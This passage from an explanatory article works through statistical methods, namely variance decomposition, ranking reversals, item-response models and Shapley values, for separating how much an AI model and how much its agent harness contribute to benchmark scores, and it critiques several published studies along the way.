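$$\frac{d \log A}{dt} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\frac{d \log Y}{dt} - \frac{d \log C}{dt}.$$

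The estimate is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.5 every year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Because $A$ is whatever remains after subtracting compute, it includes better training methods, better data, training after the initial run and any improvement in the harnesses that METR used. Isolating the effect of the harnesses would require running the old models in the new harnesses.

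## Crossing models with harnesses and dividing the variance

A harness swap uses one model, and a model swap uses one harness, so neither can show whether the same change would matter as much with a different partner. A grid can. The experimenter runs every model in every harness on the same tasks, then repeats the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. Each pairing of a model and a harness is a *cell*, and a *balanced* grid has the same number of runs in every cell. (A run here is one pass through all the tasks.)

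With $M$ models, $H$ harnesses, $S$ runs per cell and $T$ tasks, a grid takes $M \times H \times S \times T$ attempts. Wang and colleagues compared five models in five harnesses, which took 5 × 5 × 3 × 107 = 8,025 attempts. The smallest useful grid has two models and two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend that all its cells share the same task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules, and that the harnesses differ in something that could plausibly matter, such as how they shorten old history or whether they check the output before finishing.

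Crossing models with harnesses produces a table of scores. Most studies summarize the table as the percentages of variance attributed to the model, the harness and other sources. In published studies, the harness's share ranges from 0.3% to 88%.

### Splitting a score into parts

Let $y_{mhr}$ be the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $r$. Wang and colleagues write it as a sum of five terms:

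$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over the whole grid. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is the model's average over all harnesses and runs, minus $\mu$, and the harness effect $\beta_h$ is the harness's average over all models and runs, minus $\mu$. The sum of these three terms is the predicted score for each cell. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the cell's average minus that prediction, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is a single run's score minus its cell's average.

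The invented pass rates from earlier (20% and 30% for the weak model in the plain and rich harness, 40% and 70% for the strong one) have a grand mean of 40%. The model effects are −15 and +15 points, and the harness effects are −10 and +10. For the strong model in the rich harness, these effects predict 40 + 15 + 10 = 65%. The pass rate is 70%, so the interaction term is +5. The other three terms are +5, −5 and −5. The 20-point interaction calculated earlier is the sum of the absolute values of all four terms.

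To turn the terms into shares, Wang and colleagues square them and add them up over every cell and run. The total, $SS_T$, is the sum of $(y_{mhr}-\mu)^2$, and the sums for the separate terms are $SS_M$ for the model, $SS_H$ for the harness, $SS_{MH}$ for the interaction and $SS_E$ for the runs. In a balanced grid, the effects sum to zero in every direction, so the cross terms cancel and

$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E.$$

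Dividing each part by $SS_T$ gives its variance share. In the invented example, each cell adds 15² = 225 to the sum of squares for the model, 10² = 100 to that for the harness and 5² = 25 to that for the interaction, so the shares are 64%, 29% and 7%.

Squaring the effects exaggerates the differences between them. The model effect is 1.5 times the harness effect in points, but its share of the variance is 2.25 times as large. The pairing of model and harness can also matter when the interaction share is small. Here that share is only 7%, but two fifths of the 50-point gain appeared only when the strong model and the rich harness were combined.

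### Harness variance and model variance

Zhang and colleagues use a different pair of summaries. *Harness variance*, $HV(m)$, is the variance of one model's scores across the harnesses. *Model variance*, $MV(h)$, is the variance of the models' scores in one harness. They average HV over the models and MV over the harnesses, and report the ratio of the two averages.

Wang and colleagues prove how these averages relate to the shares. For a fixed model, a cell's score differs from the model's own average by $\beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$. Squaring and averaging over the grid leaves only the squares of the two terms, because the interactions for each harness sum to zero over the models. The same argument works with models and harnesses exchanged. With $N = MHS$,

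$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_M + SS_{MH}}{N}.$$

Mean HV and mean MV both include the interaction, so mean HV exceeds mean MV only when $SS_H$ exceeds $SS_M$, that is, when the harness main effect is larger than the model's. A large interaction moves the ratio closer to 1 but can't move it past 1.

Zhang and colleagues also use "MV" and "HV" for the main effects alone when they split the total variance, which can be confusing. They state their thesis in a third way, claiming that the harness and the interaction together account for more of the variance than the model does. This counts the whole interaction toward the harness, though it would be as reasonable to count it toward the model.

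### Three coding models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per cell and a limit of 50 steps per attempt. The whole grid cost $216. They built the harnesses as a series:

- The minimal harness keeps the full history in the context, gives wordy tool descriptions and doesn't retry failed tool calls.
- The improved harness compresses old history, retrieves the relevant parts of it, trims the tool descriptions and retries after errors.
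- The full harness also has the model check its work at each step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

| Pass rate | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% | 13.7 |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% | 18.5 |
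| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | |

The model effects can be read from the averages on the right: +0.1, +0.9 and −0.9 points. The harness effects are −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1. Averaging the squares gives a variance of 0.56 squared points for the model and 16.67 for the harness. The variance of the nine cells is 19.04 in all, which leaves 1.81 for the interaction. The shares are therefore 3% for the model, 88% for the harness and 9% for the interaction. Mean HV is 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.5, mean MV is 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.4, and the ratio is 7.8. (With the main effects alone, it would be almost 30.)

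The harness mattered, since every model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. But the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses were in the grid.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three models because they scored almost the same on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Models with nearly the same ability will have a small model variance in almost any harness. By contrast, one harness was deliberately minimal, and each of the others added features to the one before. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. Keeping the original nine cells and adding a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness lowers the ratio to 0.23 and raises the model's share from 3% to 81%. The gap between Haiku and Opus on Terminal-Bench 2 was larger than 20 points.

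The step limit also affects the results. In the logs, agents in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Even in the full harness, GPT-5.4 passed a smaller share of tasks (63.5%) than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did in mini-SWE-agent on the whole benchmark (64.9%). The two figures come from different task sets and settings, but they suggest that the limits may have lowered scores in every cell. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, provides more direct evidence. On its repaired version of the benchmark, moving OpenAI models from Codex to the simpler Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and raising the budget per task closed the gap. A short limit can therefore produce a large harness share that disappears when the limit is raised.

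### Six ranking reversals

A ranking reversal occurs when one model beats another in one harness but loses to it in a second. This grid has three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses, so it allows nine comparisons. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among them.

Three of the six reversals depend on gaps of half a point, or one attempt in 200. GLM beat Kimi by half a point in the minimal harness, and Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved one. In the first run alone, both pairs tied, leaving only three reversals.

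The other three depend on gaps of 2 to 5 points. These gaps look stable on these 100 tasks, because the two runs of each cell never differ by more than one task. Such close agreement is surprising, since two runs would typically differ by about three points if one task in five had a 50% chance of success. Either almost every task consistently passed or consistently failed in each cell, or the runs were less independent than they look.

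Even if results on these 100 tasks are steady, they may not carry over to other tasks. If two models get different results on 10 of the 100 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 3 points, and eight of the nine gaps between models within a harness are 3 points or smaller. As for rankings, the grid shows at most that the three models are too close to rank, which is why they were chosen.

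*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) has more data per cell and is more careful about this. It tested four models' compliance with banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases per cell. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four in a harness with a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant in one where the model could reach the bank's policy only through search (82.1%). Averaged over the models, the harnesses differed by only about 5 points. The harness made a significant difference for two models and none for a third, but such a pattern can arise by chance, and the direct test for an interaction gave p = 0.07. The paper presents its rank changes as a warning about evaluations that use a single harness, not as a precise ordering.

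### Five models in five harnesses

Wang and colleagues crossed harnesses that people actually use (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code) with five open-weight models, with three runs per cell. They computed the shares of variance separately for each set of tasks.

| Task set | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs | HV/MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 |
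| Long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 |
| Data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| Average of the four | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% | |

The model accounts for the largest share of the variance on every task set except the data workflows, where agents rarely succeed and repeated runs account for slightly more. The ratio of HV to MV is below 1 on every task set, so changing the model affects the scores more than changing the harness does.

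The harness matters most on questions about long patient histories, where an agent has to find a fact recorded dozens of sessions earlier. This fits the pattern in ARC-AGI-3, where the harness also determined what the model could still read. The ratio there also depends on which models are included. It is 1.45 with only the three models in the paper's main comparison and 0.64 when Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash are added.

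Part of the interaction share is noise. Even if every harness helped every model equally, averages of three noisy runs would not line up exactly, and the mismatch would count as interaction. The expected size of this error is

$$\frac{(M-1)(H-1)}{MH(S-1)} \times SS_E.$$

With five models, five harnesses and three runs, the fraction is 16/50. On average, chance alone would therefore produce about 6 of the 12 points of interaction share. On the data workflows it would produce about 13 of 14, so there is no evidence of an interaction. On the patient histories it would produce only 4 of 14, so there the harness probably does suit some models better than others. Chance contributes much less to the main effects, about 1.5 points each.

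No harness was best for every model. On clinical calculation, Hermes led for three models, Claude Code for one and Codex for one. But most leads were small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The 95% interval for the leader's margin excluded zero in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task set, and in both the model was GPT-OSS-120B and the leader was Claude Code.

### Almost nothing from the model or the harness

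*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, reports shares very different from those in either grid. The researchers ran three open-weight models in three harnesses: mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Each combination of model and harness made one attempt at each of 642 tasks.

| Pass rate | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
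| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and their interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65% is variation between attempts within tasks. Because each cell has only one attempt per task, this remainder combines chance with any tendency of a particular model or harness to do well on particular tasks.

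These percentages are tiny because Dan and colleagues divide the variance of single pass-or-fail outcomes. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of cell averages, and averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the differences between tasks. To compare the two studies, one can calculate the shares both ways for each grid. For single outcomes, the total variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall pass rate.

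| Grid | Variance divided up | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine cell averages | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single outcomes | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Dan and colleagues | Nine cell averages | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues | Single outcomes | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The harness's share of the variance is 88% in one grid and 0.3% in the other, mainly because the two shares have different denominators. With the same denominator, they are 0.7% and 0.3%. A harness effect of a few points is small compared with the difference between a pass and a fail, but large compared with the differences between three similar models.

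Even with a common denominator, the shares aren't comparable across grids, because they also depend on how much the models and harnesses in each grid differ. In Dan and colleagues' grid, most of the model share comes from Inkling, which scores about 8 points below the other two models. Without Inkling, the ratio of HV to MV rises from 0.22 to 0.81, but every remaining difference is under 2 points. The high pass rates also leave little room for a harness to help.

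It is more useful to give each effect's typical size in points, the square root of its variance. The row for the patient histories uses the three models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison.

| Typical effect | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, coding | 0.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Dan and colleagues, coding | 3.8 points | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
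| Wang and colleagues, patient histories | 9 points | 11 points | 5 points |

The harness effect on the patient histories is more than twice as large as in Zhang and colleagues' grid, but its share of the variance is much smaller because the model effect is larger too. Adding noise or more varied tasks changes an effect's share of the variance but not its size in points. That size still describes only the models and harnesses in the grid.

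### Eight models on 54 benchmarks

The broadest comparison, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and cost more than $300,000. It ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each in both Terminus 2 and its maker's own harness (Gemini CLI, Codex or Claude Code), with three runs per combination.

The benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that they account for about three quarters of the variance in scores. Shi and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model, a regression that gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates one effect per AI model and one per harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated model effects span 0.451, which is 5.2 times the 0.087 span of the harness effects.

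This is strong evidence that models matter more than harnesses across the range of models on sale, since the eight tested run from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. But the ratio is somewhat inflated, because a range tends to grow with the number of items, and there are eight models but only four harnesses. If both sets of effects came from normal distributions with the same spread, the range for eight would be about 1.4 times the range for four. Dividing the ratio by 1.4 gives a fairer figure of a little under 4.

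The design also omits some model-harness pairs, since only GPT models ran in Codex and only Claude models ran in Claude Code. A harness that helps any model would therefore look the same as one that helps its maker's models because of how they were trained.

An average over models can also hide large harness effects that point in opposite directions. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), models try to improve the harnesses of other agents, and the benchmark varies the harness that the improving model runs in. A shared harness did better in 11 of the 20 pairs of model and task, and the model maker's own harness did better in the other 9. Despite this near-even split, the difference in 11 of the 20 pairs was larger than the smallest that the task could reliably detect, and its direction varied. On GAIA, both GPT models did much better in Codex, while two Claude models and Kimi hardly changed.

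### Estimating effects from incomplete grids

Public leaderboards contain far more results than any one team could afford to run, but many combinations of model and harness are missing because developers submit their own harness with only the models they choose. A regression can still estimate the model and harness effects if the results overlap enough, typically by assuming that there is no interaction in the missing combinations.

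Suppose the invented table were missing the result for the strong model in the rich harness. Someone who knew only the other three results, 20%, 30% and 40%, would add the two gains to 20% and predict 50%, but the true value is 70%. The regression can't reveal this error because only the missing result would show it.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which has results for 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, usually in two harnesses per benchmark. They first predicted each score from its benchmark and price,

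$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = a + b \log(\text{price}) + c_{\text{benchmark}},$$

where $y$ is the accuracy. The left side is the log-odds, or logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. This baseline has an adjusted R² of 0.519, so it explains about half of the variance. They then added a separate term for each model, and in another version a separate term for each harness. The harness terms raised the adjusted R² by more than the model terms did.

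The design favours the harness in two ways. First, most harnesses on HAL ran on a single benchmark, so a harness term can fit whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, while each model has only one term for all the benchmarks. Second, stronger models usually cost more, so price already captures some of what makes a model better. The regression therefore compares models at equal price, which is useful to a buyer but less informative about ability. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their guidance.

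They also checked how well rankings carry over from one harness to another. On GAIA, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.17. The share of model pairs that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 58% here, compared with 50% for a random shuffle. On SciCode the ranking stayed mostly the same, and for one pair of harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard the correlation was negative. As in Zhang and colleagues' grid, models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance, so a low τ doesn't necessarily mean a strong interaction.

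*How good is your harness?*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a statistical method of this kind to attribute the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores to models and harnesses. It finds that picking the best harness gives a gain comparable to picking the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others. Because this compares extremes, the result depends on how many poor harnesses and models the leaderboard contains. Guo and colleagues interpret the same leaderboard more cautiously. They find gaps between harnesses much larger than the reported standard errors, but reject a "harness-only interpretation" because the tasks still need a model that can plan, code and debug.

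Item-response models work at the level of single tasks. Psychologists developed them for exams, where people answer different questions and the questions differ in difficulty. In a simple version for agents, the chance $P_{mhi}$ that model $m$ in harness $h$ passes task $i$ follows

$$\log\frac{P_{mhi}}{1-P_{mhi}} = \theta_m + \phi_h - d_i,$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\phi_h$ is the harness's contribution and $d_i$ is the task's difficulty. Two agents don't have to attempt the same tasks for a fair comparison, as long as enough others link them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into independent model and harness parts in this way, and their analysis of leaderboard data supports the claim that harness effects are large.

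Working in log-odds changes what counts as an interaction. A harness that raises one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93% gives them different gains in points but about the same gain in log-odds. An item-response model treats these as nearly the same effect, which makes sense near the ceiling. But with only separate terms for model and harness, it cannot represent a harness that suits one model in particular. For the invented table with the missing cell, it would predict 53% instead of 50%, still far from 70%.

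### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang and colleagues defend the strongest version of the claim, which they call the *Binding Constraint Thesis*. They argue that on long tasks, with leading models of similar ability, harness variance is often at least as large as model variance. Besides their own grid, they cite SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models span only 4.9 points in the SEAL harness, about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gains by moving to Claude Code. They also cite drops of 34 to 48 points on HAL when a model moves from SWE-agent to a general-purpose harness.

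Their theoretical argument rests on the harness's control over what happens after an error, which matters more in longer tasks. This explains how a bad harness can ruin a good model, but not how large the effect is among harnesses that already pass errors back, as even a plain shell loop does. The argument also leaves out that the model has to be able to respond well to an error message.

The evidence against the thesis comes from wider samples. The model made more difference than the harness in Shi and colleagues' 54 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues' four task sets and Dan and colleagues' coding grid. Zhang and colleagues would accept a grid as a refutation if mean MV exceeded mean HV on long tasks among models of comparable ability. They admit they have no clean test of which models are comparable, because the leaderboards they would use already mix models with harnesses. A defender can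 therefore answer most counterexamples by saying that the models were too far apart in ability. Wang and colleagues' models are not at the frontier, and Inkling is clearly weaker than Kimi K3.

The thesis also restricts which models are compared, but not which harnesses. If the models must be similar but the harnesses can range from one with no retries to one that can return to an earlier state, the harness will usually account for more of the difference in results. A fairer test would compare leading models and leading harnesses, all chosen by the same rule before anyone sees the results. Among these studies, the closest to such a test is the part of Dan and colleagues' grid that runs GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in three general-purpose coding harnesses. In that part, neither the choice of model nor the choice of harness mattered much.

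The harness therefore matters more than the model for some choices. Someone who has already narrowed the field to two or three leading models may gain more from fixing a weak harness than from switching models. Someone deciding whether a small, cheap model will do should expect the model to matter more. For a milestone announcement, readers learn very little from the harness's share of the variance in another study, because they need to know how this model compares with its predecessor in this harness. A grid with two models and two harnesses would answer that question.

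These shares all describe accuracy, but Vats and Golev found that harnesses differed much more in token use. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while its pass rates differed by 1.5 points. For a typical model and task set in Wang and colleagues' grid, the harness that used the most tokens used 2.6 times as many as the one that used the fewest. The most accurate harness also used the fewest tokens in only 3 of 20 cases.

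## Dividing credit with Shapley values

Variance shares summarise a grid of models and harnesses, but people usually want to divide one score. That requires a rule for dividing the points that appear only when the model and harness work together. Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953, for players who must divide what they earn together.

### How the rule works

Here the players are the parts of an AI system, which can be the model and the harness, the components of one harness, or several models working as a team. A *coalition* $S$ is any set of parts in place together. Its value $v(S)$ is the system's score when a baseline replaces every part outside $S$. For a harness component, the baseline can be the same harness with that component switched off. For a model, it has to be another model or an assumed score of zero.

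The rule builds the system one part at a time. In each possible order, a part earns whatever the score gains at the moment it joins, and its *Shapley value* is the average of those gains over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ parts, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The square bracket is what part $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. With five parts, each part has 16 brackets. Two of them are its add-one-in gain and its leave-one-out drop, which have a weight of one fifth each. The other 14 share the remaining three fifths.

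Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, list four conditions (axioms) that only this rule satisfies:

- *Efficiency.* The values sum to the difference between the full system and the one made only of baselines.
- *Symmetry.* Two parts that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- *Null player.* A part that never changes the score gets zero.
- *Linearity.* If someone averages the scores from two sets of tasks, the values average in the same way.

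Efficiency removes the double counting in ablations. If a gain needs three components, each gets a third of it. With $w_T$ again standing for the part of the gain that needs the whole group $T$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w_T}{|T|}.$$

The sum runs over all the groups that include $i$. The values add up to the total, but they don't show how the parts depend on each other. In the invented example with two search tools that overlap and two browser tools that need each other, all four have a Shapley value of 10 points. But deleting one search tool would lose no points, while deleting one browser tool would lose 20.

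### A model and a harness

Two parts have only two orders, so the harness gets

$$\phi_H = \tfrac12\bigl[v(H) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(M,H) - v(M)\bigr],$$

and the model gets the same expression with the letters exchanged. In the invented table with pass rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, the harness gets half of 10 plus half of 30, which is 20 points. The model gets half of 20 plus half of 40, which is 30. Together they account for the 50-point gain. Each part receives what it adds alone, plus half of the 20-point interaction.

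In most agents, the model scores nothing without a harness and the harness scores nothing without a model. Whichever part is added last then gets credit for the whole score, so averaging over the two orders gives each part half, whatever the model and harness. The harness that Lee and colleagues built on Terminal-Bench 2 gets credit for 18.8 points when Haiku scored 37.6% in it and 38.2 points when Opus scored 76.4%. A hundred-line loop around an excellent model would also get half. The even split comes from the symmetry condition, so it gives no information about either part.

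### The baseline decides the split

ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning. We can treat the adapter as a part and the Standard harness as "no adapter". We still have to choose what replaces Astra when we remove it.

If the absent model scores zero in both harnesses, the adapter gets half of 0 plus half of 35.9, or about 18 points. If GPT-5.6 Sol takes its place, the adapter raises Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, a gain of 30.5 points, so the adapter gets half of 30.5 plus half of 35.9, or about 33 points.

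| In place of the adapter | In place of Astra | Astra's value | Harness's value | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness at all | No model | 49.3 | 49.3 | 98.6 |
| Standard harness | No model | 80.65 | 17.95 | 98.6 |
| Standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6 | 33.2 | 90.8 |

The last row is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% on the public games, while the other three scores come from the Semi-Private ones. (Using Sol's 25-point gain on the public games instead would give the adapter about 30 points.)

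The harness's share is 50%, 18% or 37% depending on the row, although Astra's final score is the same in every row. Each split is right for its own comparison. The first two rows divide the whole score, including what earlier systems could already do. The last divides the improvement over the previous model, which is closer to what people mean when they ask what was behind a new record. The split also depends on the effort setting. At low effort, the second row's method would give the adapter 40 points instead of 18.

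### All 32 subsets of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, calculated exact Shapley values for the components of a small harness. Each component is a block of instructions in the prompt:

- planning, which asks the model to plan before each action;
- tool use, which defines commands for searching, looking things up and submitting an answer;
- memory, a format for keeping track of facts;
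- structured reasoning, a format for each step of the argument;
- reflection, a request for the model to evaluate its own work.

Liu ran all 32 subsets with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions need facts from several articles and are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The agent could take at most four steps. Liu also ran the larger Llama-3.1-70B, two small Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, bringing the total to 118 configurations. Liu used ten random seeds for only 16 configurations, all on HotpotQA with the 8B model.

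The table uses a 100-point scale. The gains and drops follow from Liu's published scores for the subsets.

| Component | HotpotQA: add-one-in gain | HotpotQA: leave-one-out drop | HotpotQA: Shapley value | GSM8K: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 23.7 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.4 |
| Structured reasoning | 5.2 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Reflection | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| Memory | 2.8 | −4.4 | −1.6 | 1.5 |
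| Planning | −3.7 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −5.7 |
| Sum | 28.3 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 24.0 |

On HotpotQA, the five components together raised the score by 16.3 points, from 4.7 to 21.0. Only the Shapley values sum to this gain, apart from rounding. Liu reports that tool use captures 70% of the value, with the sum of the absolute values as the denominator. Tool use accounts for 109% of the actual gain. The share exceeds 100% because planning and memory have negative values.

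Tool use also includes the command for submitting an answer. An agent without it has no proper way to submit what it has found, and Liu warns that the Shapley value of tool use partly reflects this. The value would probably be smaller if every configuration, including the baseline, could submit an answer.

On GSM8K, the values sum to 24 points, the accuracy of the agent with all five components. An agent with only tool use, structured reasoning and reflection reached 43%. Shapley values divide the full system's score and don't identify the best subset of components. They were still a decent guide here. Deleting the components with negative values would have left a score of 42% on GSM8K and 27.1 on HotpotQA, where the best subset scored 28.4. This isn't guaranteed to work in general, because removing one component changes the values of the others.

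#### Components that help in one subset and hurt in another

Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score by about 7 points, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by 9. In 18 of the 20 largest interactions of this kind, a component that hurts when added to a small subset of components helps when added to a larger one. The Shapley value averages over such reversals, so a component with a value near zero may do nothing, or it may help a lot in some combinations and hurt a lot in others.

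These particular reversals are weak evidence. None of the 20 was significant after Liu corrected for the number of tests, and the Shapley values were computed from the same single-seed runs. When averaged over ten seeds, the score for planning, tool use, structured reasoning and reflection fell from 25.4 to 17.0, and the score for tool use alone fell from 28.4 to 23.3. The ten-seed averages still show a reversal, but a much smaller one. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 1.8 points, while adding it to tool use and reflection raised the score by 2.7.

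Liu concludes that developers can't build a good harness by adding one component at a time, and claims that on GSM8K this search would stop at tool use alone. But the published scores contradict this example. Adding reflection to tool use raised the score from 22% to 33%, so the search would have continued, and its next step could have reached the best subset, which scored 43%.

An additive model, with one fixed effect per component and no interactions, explains 91.6% of the variance across the 32 HotpotQA scores. It also predicted left-out subsets better than a model with interactions between pairs. Liu takes this to mean that people can assess components independently. However, in the published scores, whether tool use is included explains about 86% of the variance on its own. The additive effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of what remains. The rest is some mixture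 of interactions and noise, and one seed isn't enough to separate them.

The values also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the single-seed score by 7.2 points for the 8B Llama and raised it by 7.2 for the 70B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Liu tested eight configurations, and those with one to five components all scored between 39.5 and 39.8. Once Haiku had the tools, the other four components made no measurable difference. (Liu also reports a 5% loss from adding memory for Haiku, which doesn't fit in that range.)

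### When another model stands in for the missing part

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CapaBench, a benchmark that assigns Shapley values to four modules of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The tested model runs the modules that count as present, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs the absent ones. This gives 16 configurations, one for each way of dividing the modules between the two models.

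The values therefore sum to the gain over an all-Llama agent. On maths problems, that agent solved 18.0%, and an agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet running all four modules solved 83.4%. Of the 65.4-point difference, action received 44.2 points, reasoning 13.1, reflection 4.2 and planning 3.8. Because CapaBench swaps the model module by module, it measures how much better Claude is than Llama at each job. The low value for planning doesn't show that the agent could do without a planning step.

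Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of stand-in matters by replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on robot cooperation tasks. The sizes of the values changed, but the rankings from the two stand-ins agreed on 92% of pairs of tested models for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Chance agreement would be 50%. The paper reports an overall rate of 85%, but these four rates average 77%. The rankings are therefore fairly stable for the modules that matter most and close to random for reflection.

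Yang and colleagues also used the values to build a mixed agent, picking the model with the highest value for each module. It beat every single-model agent on four of the seven task sets, by 1.5 to 5.8 points, and tied with the best on two. On maths it scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% of an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B throughout. That gap could be chance, but they measured each model's value in agents where Llama ran the other modules, and there is no reason to expect the same value next to three strong models.

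### What the values cost

Computing exact Shapley values for $k$ components requires a score for each of the $2^k$ configurations. Five components require 32 scores, eight require 256, and twenty require more than a million. Each score takes at least one pass through the tasks.

Experimenters usually estimate Shapley values by sampling the orders in which parts are added. They draw a random order, add the parts one at a time, and score the system before the first addition and after each one. One order of $n$ parts takes $n+1$ scores and gives one gain for every part. Averaging each part's gains over $K$ random orders estimates all the Shapley values, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, similarly samples subsets of an agent's tools and reports consistent scores across repeated runs on API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks.

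Even sampling can take many attempts. Li and colleagues estimate the value of each rule, example and script inside a written skill. For a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks, ten orders and two ways of removing a part, they count 2 × 10 × 51 × 40 = 40,800 attempts. To reduce this, they use only eight tasks per order, the same eight at every step. They also stop an order early once the partial skill scores about as well as the full one, and assign the remaining parts a value of zero. By their formula, this takes about 1,860 attempts.

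The reduced version is also less precise, because it estimates each part's value from at most 80 pairs of attempts. Even if pairing removes most of the noise, as in the earlier example where only a fifth of the tasks were uncertain, the standard error is about 3.5 points. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the full skill raised the score from 48.3% to 65.0%. Divided among 50 parts, that 16.7-point gain averages a third of a point per part. This many attempts is enough to find a few very useful or harmful parts, but not to rank the rest.

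### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Li and colleagues object that many coalitions aren't working systems. If someone deletes a script but leaves the text that refers to it, the score measures how well the agent copes with a broken document. Liu's agents that couldn't submit an answer have the same problem. Li and colleagues therefore allow only the orders in which each part joins after the parts it needs.

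This avoids the broken coalitions but changes who gets the credit. If the clicking tool needs the numbering tool, the only valid order adds numbering first and clicking second, so clicking gets all 20 points and numbering gets none. Under the original rule, each got 10. The four axioms allowed only one set of values, but these values depend on how the valid orders are sampled, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their way is the only correct one.

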